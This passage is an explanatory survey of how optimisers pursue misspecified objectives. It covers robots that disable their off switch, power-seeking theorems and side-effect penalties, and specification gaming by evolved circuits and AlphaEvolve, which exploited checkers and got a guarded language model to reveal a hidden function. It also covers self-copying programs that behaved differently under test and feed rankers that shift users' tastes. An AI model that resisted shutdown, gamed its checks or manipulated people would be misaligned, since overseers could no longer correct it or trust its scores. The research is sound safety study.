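Another way to make a goal modest is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose the coffee robot accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Leaving the person alone has a 99% chance, so it passes. But disabling the person also passes, and the rule doesn't favour either plan, so the robot picks whichever its search finds first. If the threshold is raised to 99.5%, leaving the person alone no longer passes, and all the remaining plans interfere with the off switch.

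Crawford also mentions an objection from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, that a machine which doesn't try very hard might build another machine that does. He dismisses this as a thought experiment inside a thought experiment. The objection is speculative, but it follows from the satisficing rule, since building a machine that pursues the goal without restraint is one way to be 95% sure of getting the coffee.

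Grace doubts that useful machines need to be maximisers, and no physical system can maximise perfectly anyway, because the calculation is too hard. Her house-tidying robot is what she calls a "weak pseudo-agent". Another might run a supermarket chain by making plans and forecasts as a good manager would, without ever considering a plan to manipulate everybody's brain. She thinks buyers will want such machines, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

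This is a good argument against assuming that every capable system will behave like the coffee robot, but a weaker argument that capable systems will be safe. As Grace herself points out, buyers will choose the degree of goal-seeking that suits them, and because some of the harm will fall on other people, that will probably be more than is good for society.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

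Russell claimed that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which this must happen. In their model, people care about *L* features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only a smaller number, *J*. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the machine can increase one only by reducing another.

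Their example is a system that recommends posts. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so the objective is advertising revenue plus engagement quality. Suppose advertising revenue and engagement quality start low, diversity and well-being start high, and no value can fall below zero.

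| Stage | Advertising and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's objective | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The machine's score keeps rising, while the value to people rises and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. They also proved that the loss to people can be arbitrarily large if an omitted feature can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This holds whichever features the designers leave out and whichever algorithm the machine uses.

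The theorems assume that more is always better under the objective and that the machine pursues the objective to the limit. Fetching a single cup of coffee doesn't fit these assumptions, and neither does a route planner that can't affect most of what people care about. LeCun was therefore right to single out open-ended objectives. One obvious remedy is to stop optimising partway, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting how strongly a machine optimises. In the example, though, the designers can't tell when to stop, because they can't measure what is in the last column of the table.

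Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two other remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave unchanged every feature that the objective omits. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for people, but the designers would have to protect a long list of features they had failed to write down. The second is for people to keep revising the objective, as LeCun proposed. This provably helps if the machine never wastes resources, if each version of the objective includes the features that matter most at the time, and if the world changes slowly enough for people to respond. The machine must also not obstruct the revisions. Under similar assumptions, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

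### How many objectives favour staying on

The coffee problem concerns a single objective. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how common the same behaviour is across all objectives. They studied Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. They assumed that the agent always makes the best possible choices.

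Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. The general proof also rearranges rewards. If an objective makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another final state produces an objective that doesn't. So staying on is the better choice under at least half of the rearrangements of any objective. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel, raised this minimum to three quarters for a small example with four final states.

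Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from a range of possible goals, *V\** is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other permanent state has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose whichever of the two has the higher reward.

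In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues' proof of this tendency doesn't show that such agents would harm anybody. They only conjectured that the agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledged that designers don't choose objectives at random.

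Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting behaviour by counting objectives. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and three others are available, the same counting suggests that 97% of objectives favour entering Dreamland. The reply that a clever agent would see Dreamland as just another kind of shutdown relies on something other than the count.

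Thorstad also compares the argument to saying that he is lucky not to rob old ladies, because he would rob them if the values he places on helping and robbing them were swapped. His upbringing made that swap very unlikely, and training might do the same for a machine. This is a strong objection to treating "most objectives" as "most machines that people will build". It doesn't affect Russell's robot, whose objective is given, but Thorstad's other main point does. Finding power useful is very different from pursuing it to the point of catastrophe, just as wanting money is different from robbing a bank. A robot that will give up a hundredth of a cup of coffee to stay on is still far from taking over the world.

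*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea that power is useful for most goals is partly true but probably doesn't predict much, because one often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The idea is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of getting almost absolute power.

Turner himself later argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward during training strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and that the trained system needn't seek reward at all. The best policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor guide to the network that training produces. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) regretted that mistaking reward for the system's goal had led him to spend thousands of hours on the power-seeking theorems. He still worried about people deliberately turning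 models into agents and giving them large projects.

His argument is also a problem for LeCun's safeguard terms. If reward only shapes habits, a penalty in the reward doesn't become a term in the machine's own objective. It discourages the behaviour in situations like those in training, but a robot that has learned not to push people in a simulated kitchen might not behave the same way in a real one.

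### Penalties for side effects

The list of penalties in the coffee problem fails because each penalty covers only a particular action. Researchers have tried to write a single penalty for side effects in general. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise be. Breaking a vase is penalised because no later action can restore it, while moving a chair incurs almost no penalty because the chair can be moved back.

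The word "otherwise" turned out to be hard to define. In one of their test worlds, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never did anything, the unbroken vase counts as a change, so the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. If the penalty compares the world with its original condition, the agent tries to prevent changes made by other people, such as a diner eating a meal. The researchers avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

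Turner and colleagues developed a related method called attainable utility preservation, which forms part of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It penalises any change in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In a simplified form, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

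Here *R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. Each *Q* measures how well the agent could do at one of *n* other goals after that action. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the coffee robot's other goals are household jobs worth 100 points each. A 1% chance of a shutdown lowers the expected score for each job to 99, and disabling the person or locking the door raises it back to 100. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for this 1-point change is 0.1, far more than the robot gains from either action. The penalty for the lie about electric shocks is 0.07, which is also enough to prevent it. One term therefore covers all three actions without the designers having to think of any of them.

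The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalises the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Relative reachability penalises only losses, and a robot loses no ability by protecting itself from shutdown. In one small grid world, the agent was shut down after two steps, before it could reach its goal, unless it disabled its off switch. An agent with the attainable utility penalty left the switch alone and was shut down, while one with the relative reachability penalty disabled the switch.

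In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a much more complicated game in which patterns grow and spread by themselves. A single randomly generated extra goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks with fewer side effects, though it performed somewhat worse. In the same year Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In 2022 Turner and others connected this to uncertainty about the objective. If an agent expects to learn its true objective later, its best plan is to balance its current task against its ability to do many others, which is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommended.

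Results from games are weak evidence about machines that can search for gaps in the penalty. Stuart Armstrong described one such gap in 2020. An agent could build a second machine to pursue its goal, and have that machine restrict the agent so that the agent's abilities stay at the expected level. The formula measures only the agent's abilities, so the penalty stays small even though nothing restricts the second machine. Only a very capable agent could exploit this gap.

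Somebody also has to choose λ. At 0.005, the penalty is smaller than the gain from avoiding a shutdown, so the coffee robot goes back to interfering with the off switch. If fetching coffee changes the robot's other prospects by 0.2 points because it uses up supplies, a λ of 5 makes the penalty for doing its job a full point, and it does nothing. A wide range of values between these is suitable, but whoever chooses will be under pressure to get more work out of the machine. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner called the setting a knob and expected people to turn it too far.

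## Evolved circuits, simulated traffic and AlphaEvolve: narrow optimisers that exploited gaps

The coffee robot is hypothetical, but engineers have built many optimisers whose solutions were as odd as locking the kitchen door. Most were as narrow as a route planner, so if narrow optimisers behave sensibly by default, these should have too.

### Circuits that used the room around them

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) let a computer design a circuit by trial and error. The circuit had to tell apart electronic tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. Thompson used a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections depend on settings in memory. He limited the search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells and provided no clock. Many people thought the task was impossible,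 because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, so there were about 10<sup>542</sup> possible designs. The search worked like breeding:

1. Start with 50 random strings.
2. Load each string into the real chip, play it ten half-second tones in random order, and score the output.
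3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 49 places with offspring of high-scoring strings, usually by joining parts of two parents, and change two or three bits in each.
5. Go back to step 2.

The score was

$$\frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t-k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where *i* is the circuit's total output during a tone, *S*<sub>1</sub> contains the five low tones and *S*<sub>10</sub> the five high ones. Thompson had to add the two corrections, *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>. Without them, a useless circuit that connected its input straight to its output earned a small score, and the search got stuck there.

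The best circuit worked perfectly after about 4,100 generations. On the way, the search produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". To find out how the final circuit worked, he held cells at constant values and watched for changes in performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no wired path to the output. Holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

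The circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during the search. It began to fail when he warmed the chip with a light bulb, and again when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%.

Thompson's circuit shows how a real option set can be larger than the designers' description of it, although this wasn't specification gaming, since the circuit did its job and Thompson had hoped for unconventional designs. Each option was described as an arrangement of logic gates, but it was physically a piece of silicon with its own heat, delays and stray fields. The search also had no world model, the *M* in the first section's formula, because Thompson's equipment measured what each circuit did instead of predicting it. Unlike a route planner, which can use only what its map describes, the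 search could use anything that affected the measured voltage.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that did go wrong. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at a frequency of 25 kilohertz. He gave the search ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but none of the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. At first he rewarded only oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had no partial successes to improve. He then added a reward for any strong output, even noise, and 10 of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

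Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They worked as radio receivers, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The equipment sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, and the signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score. The reward for a strong output was a proxy objective, and receiving a signal was an easier way to satisfy it than generating one.

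Some of the circuits that did oscillate stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, an object that no description of the option set would have included. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to observe them.

### Evolution inside a computer

A simulation should be safer, because only what a programmer has included can affect a simulated circuit. Bird and Layzell used this to explain why nobody could evolve a truly new kind of sensor in software. It is also a good argument for the default claim, but it assumes that programmers know what they have included.

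Narrow optimisers often don't do what their designers intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects researchers' anecdotes of this. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which counted as fast movement. Another program repaired software by trial and error, scoring each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With no answers left to compare, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others.

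Charles Ofria, who studies evolution with self-copying programs, wanted to stop his programs from becoming faster at copying themselves. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Soon the population consisted of programs that did not copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, but copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Ofria had removed every mutant that was fast during the test, so the only fast programs left were those that were slow when tested. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that the programs had no plans and no knowledge of Ofria.

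### More capable agents and worse results

Anecdotes can't show whether the problem gets worse as systems become more capable. In the main experiment on this question, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. They trained the agents on nine proxy objectives and then scored their behaviour on the true objective, which was not used in training.

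They varied the agent's capability in four ways. They mainly increased the size of its neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. The table gives the results for larger networks.

| Environment and true objective | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true score fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
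|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes and gentle acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID: a balance of health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
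| Riverraid: points and smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid: points | Reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible | No | No |
| Diabetes: low total cost, including hospital visits | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The best-known result comes from the third row. Cars drive along a simulated motorway while others try to join from a slip road. The agent controls the acceleration of some of the joining cars and observes only those cars and the ones directly in front of and behind them. People want short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars, which sounds like nearly the same goal.

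Agents with small networks joined the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never joined. The cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room for them, and because those cars greatly outnumbered the ones waiting, the average speed went up. But the average commute got much longer because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

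Average speed and average commute time can both rise, as in this invented example. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway, one is on the slip road, and all have 3 kilometres to go. If the tenth car joins, all ten travel at 20 metres a second and take 150 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres a second and take 120 seconds. The average speed of all ten cars rises from 20 to 22.5 metres a second. But if the tenth car is still waiting when the simulation ends after 600 seconds, the average commute rises from 150 seconds to at least 168.

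The change was probably sudden because the agent gains only by stopping completely. A car that hesitates and then joins still slows the traffic behind it. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, and they found four among the nine proxies. This is a problem for the argument that gradual testing will reveal faults in time, because a series of tests on small networks would have shown agents joining the motorway normally.

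Training time and fineness of control mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true score, but longer training eventually did when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true score while the proxy score stayed about the same. Some Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving without shooting, found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

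The count of five failures in nine slightly overstates how bad the results were. In the COVID simulation, the larger agents imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They failed only because the true objective included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason. The larger diabetes agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The study priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra treatment loses money if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 units. Many patients would still prefer it. The motorway proxy was also unusually poor, the only one the researchers found to be negatively correlated with the true objective. But true scores also fell where the correlation was clearly positive, so checking that proxy and true scores usually rose together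 would have wrongly reassured a designer.

The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They tested several detectors on five tasks. Each detector had at least one task on which it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

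Later work supports the general finding more strongly than the claim that the change is sudden. In October 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI optimised language models against a model trained to imitate a judge. The real judge's score rose and then fell, as in Riverraid, but the curve was smooth and fairly predictable, and the fall was not noticeably worse for larger language models. In 2024 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the damage in the traffic, COVID and diabetes simulations by penalising agents for reaching situations very different from those a trusted agent would reach.

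*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple mathematical account of why a proxy can look good and still do harm. It splits the reward *r* for an answer into two parts:

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

Here *q* is how acceptable the answer really is, *s* is an irrelevant feature that happened to please the people who supplied the training data, and α is the share of the reward that depends on *q*. Suppose α is one half and *s* is a confident tone. An answer with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 earns 0.55, while a worse answer with *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.9 earns 0.75. The paper describes a constructed case in which the reward seems to predict acceptable answers during training, yet optimising for it makes them rarer.

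### AlphaEvolve and the checking code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines Thompson's kind of search with a language model. It keeps a population of computer programs, and the language model writes new versions of the better ones. A separate program scores each version. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for another 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

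AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in the checking code, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon". This happened on the first problem they tried, where AlphaEvolve had to propose a mathematical function and the checker estimated areas under curves. Such estimates usually use a curve's height at only certain points. The curve sin²(10π*x*), for example, is zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so a checker that uses only those points calculates an area of zero, although the real area is one half. AlphaEvolve repeatedly produced highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the estimate and got impossibly high scores. For later problems of this kind, the researchers allowed only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, which a computer can measure accurately.

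Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain, given how many pairs of its points are connected. The answer is a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph. The checker joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. But a straight line between two points on the same arc runs below the arc. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and its score beat the proven optimum. The researchers had asked it only for 100 lists of numbers, without explaining the problem. When they replaced the straight lines with lines that can never run below the true curve, AlphaEvolve converged on the right answer.

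In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify hidden functions. The programs could pay to ask a cheap language model simple questions, and the researchers had told that model not to reveal the function. The programs came to ask questions that made it mention the function anyway, for example by remarking that it was easy to decide whether 1/(*x* + 6) was periodic. After that, the best programs were those that got it to reveal the function fastest. The researchers stopped this by treating any answer other than "yes" or "no" as "yes".

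### What exact checking can fix

Many of these gaps exist because computers normally round numbers to a limited number of digits, and a search can exploit the errors. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) reports that a program for finding proofs "proved" that 2 = 3 when its checker accepted approximate arithmetic. The researchers then limited that check to fractions, which a computer can calculate exactly, and the false proof no longer worked.

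Exact arithmetic is slow, so a common solution is to search with a fast checker and verify the best result with a strict one. In August 2026, for example, AlphaEvolve helped lower the best known bound on a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) explains that the search used ordinary approximate numbers, and a separate program then converted the solution to fractions and recalculated everything. Logarithms can't usually be written as fractions, so the program rounded each one up or down to a nearby fraction, whichever kept the bound valid.

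It also matters which code the system can change. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a setup in which AlphaEvolve can edit one block of code while the scoring code stays fixed. Even then, as *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out, the person who writes the score has to make sure it reflects the mathematics. Exact arithmetic would not have helped with the triangles, because the checker was measuring the wrong area. It also doesn't help when a test covers too few cases. In a tiling problem, Georgiev and colleagues scored AlphaEvolve only on grids whose side was a perfect square. One of the resulting programs was optimal on all of those grids but erratic on other sizes, much as Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperatures it had been exposed to.

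A surprising score is sometimes a real result rather than an exploit. The same researchers believed they knew every case in which a certain inequality holds, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results suggested that the inequality held in more cases than they thought. They then found that they had overlooked one of their own conditions, and another mathematician later proved the two corrected inequalities. They could settle the question because mathematics has an exact definition of success. Traffic planners have no exact definition of a good road system, so nobody can write an exact checker for one.

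### Why the absurd solutions stayed in the laboratory

These cases refute the idea that narrow optimisers behave sensibly by default, but none of them caused harm outside the experiments. The radio circuits received signals from nearby computers without affecting them. The program that deleted the answer files spoiled only its own score and those of the other candidates. When researchers corrected a score, no system interfered.

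Someone who agrees with the Google Maps objection can find these cases reassuring. The faults were bizarre but easy to fix, and impossible scores often made them easy to notice. The engineers who evolved circuits did not have to add rules against sabotaging the laboratory. On this reading, a bad objective in a narrow system produces a useless answer, which an engineer discards before trying again.

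Critics can reply that the systems used anything within reach that improved the score, including stray electromagnetic fields, files on a disk and another language model. They left everything else alone because it offered no gain or because the search couldn't find a way to use it. If so, they were harmless because of their surroundings, and a system with more within reach would exploit more of it, as some general AI agents did in 2025 and 2026.

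The critics seem to explain better how these systems worked, but the search method was also a protection, because it advanced by small changes that each had to improve the score. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, because slight improvements then didn't raise the score. Layzell had to reward noise for the same reason. A scheme to take control of a neighbouring computer would take many steps and score nothing until the last one, so a search like theirs would almost certainly never find it. A general planner could work out such a scheme in its world model before taking the first step.

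## Social media feeds: a narrow optimiser whose choices act on people

The evolved circuits and AlphaEvolve were in laboratories when they exploited gaps, and the only harm was to test scores. A feed ranker, the program that decides which posts a person sees first on Facebook or X, has options almost as limited as theirs. It can only put other people's posts in order, and can't write a post, send a message or open an account. But billions of people read the result.

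### How a ranker orders posts

When somebody opens the app, the ranker goes through four steps:

1. Collect posts that it could show this person.
2. For each post, predict the chance that the person will like it, reply to it, share it and so on.
3. Multiply each chance by a weight and add up the results.
4. Sort the posts by their totals, highest first.

In symbols, the score of a post is

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

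where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the predicted chance of reaction *k* and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that reaction. In April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of reaction, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Facebook's can use more than 10,000 signals to make its predictions. The predictions come from machine learning, but people choose the weights.

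Suppose a reader could see three posts, and the ranker predicts these reactions:

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score with all weights at 1 | Score with weights of 1, 5 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 40% | 2% | 1% | **0.43** | 0.80 |
| News about a local school | 20% | 3% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 10% | 6% | 0.21 | **2.35** |

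Changing the weights reverses the order, although the posts, the reader and the predictions are the same. The second set of weights comes from a points system that Facebook used to measure its success after 2018. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article about leaked company documents, reports that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment thirty.

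A feed ranker has only one of the four limits on an optimiser, a narrow set of options. Its world model includes people's reactions, which Google's route search leaves out. Its objective is a proxy for what readers and the company want, and nobody checks the order of posts before it appears on the screen. The ranker's output also changes the people whose reactions it predicts. Drivers who follow Google Maps can congest a road, but the route doesn't change where they want to go. Someone who reads a feed may come away angrier, follow a new account, or learn what kind of post gets noticed, and the ranker then uses data from that changed person to make its next predictions.

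### Facebook's three objectives

Facebook's ranker at first maximised clicks, and later also the time people spent in the app. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new aim, which the company called "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends, and he predicted that they would spend less time on Facebook. The leaked documents show that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and it feared that users would eventually leave.

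By the company's own measures, the change worked. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. But people also comment when they are angry. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people supposedly say. It received 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its posts about animals and self-care.

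People who wrote posts adapted to the weights. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The ranker rewarded people who wrote insults, so it later had more insults to choose from, even though it could not write any itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* treats this incentive as a more serious problem than "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own. It finds no strong support for widespread effects from filter bubbles.

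Many publishers and parties had lost readers, which gave them a reason to blame Facebook. The outside evidence is also weak. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway.

The history of the "angry" emoji is better evidence, because Facebook changed the emoji's weight and measured what happened. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article, traces this history through the same collection of documents. From 2017 an angry reaction counted as much as five likes. Staff soon suspected that this would promote spam and clickbait, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain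 misinformation. Facebook cut the weight to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

Facebook also had something like a safeguard term. It could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, so this usually moved a bad post far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion, which was enough to put them at the top even after halving.

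### What LeCun and Russell concluded

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the 2019 argument over the coffee-fetching robot, LeCun said that Facebook, where he worked, had replaced its objectives once problems appeared. Russell answered that this "makes my point for me", because a company full of competent engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people for hours a day. He added that the ranker was probably still maximising a fixed objective, inside a corporation that was maximising profit. LeCun replied that correcting bad side effects as they emerge is normal.

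The documents that came out two years later support both of them, but Russell more. One of LeCun's examples of a correction was that Facebook now favoured posts shared by friends over posts from publishers. This was part of the 2018 change, and months before the debate Facebook's researchers had reported that the change was causing a new problem by making political parties more negative.

LeCun was right that engineers could fix such faults, as they did with the angry emoji, but that fix took about three years. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed another repair, which was to remove a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions". So the company was using the faulty measure to decide whether to accept the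 repair. It had made the change for health and civic posts that spring, but it did not announce wider tests of a similar one until August 2021.

This is a problem for the design claim that only an incompetent team would build a dangerous system. Each of Facebook's weights was a plausible measure of something people valued, and none was as gross a fault as leaving the brakes off a car. Some employees saw the flaws early. The company could respond slowly because the ranker had no way to resist a change and did its damage gradually.

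Russell also argued that this kind of harm is unusually hard to correct. A government can measure and tax pollution, but it is much harder to put a price on changes to what people want and believe. He advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because those systems would learn to manipulate them.

### Can a ranker gain by changing tastes?

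An invented example shows how this could happen without anybody intending it. A viewer has a 30% chance of clicking on a nature documentary on any day. The chance for a video of people quarrelling starts at 20% but rises by 5 points each time the viewer sees one, up to 60%. Over three days, showing only documentaries gets an average of 0.9 clicks, and showing only quarrels gets 0.75. Over ten days, the averages are 3 and 4.2. A ranker that maximises today's clicks will show the documentary, while one that maximises clicks over ten days will show quarrels from the start. The second ranker makes the viewer more likely to click on quarrels only because doing so gets more clicks overall.

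Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. Designers might try to prevent the system from changing its user base by building a short-sighted ranker, but the paper shows that short-sightedness is easy to lose by accident.

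In its simplest test, an agent plays a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The agent is supposed to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added a common technique that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. The rewards hadn't changed, but agents in large groups often learned to cooperate. Those that had cooperated earlier were getting the extra point when the technique compared agents, so it copied them.

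Krueger and his co-authors then simulated a news recommender. The same technique made it more accurate, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The experiment shows that a training method can amplify such an effect. It doesn't show that real readers respond this way, because the researchers had programmed the simulated users to become more interested in whatever topic the ranker put first.

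*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a more detailed simulation. Its simulated users behave more predictably when they have certain tastes, so a ranker gains by moving them towards those tastes. The table compares three rankers, and the last column scores how well the posts users chose matched their initial tastes.

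| Ranker | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted | **7.49** | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | **6.21** |

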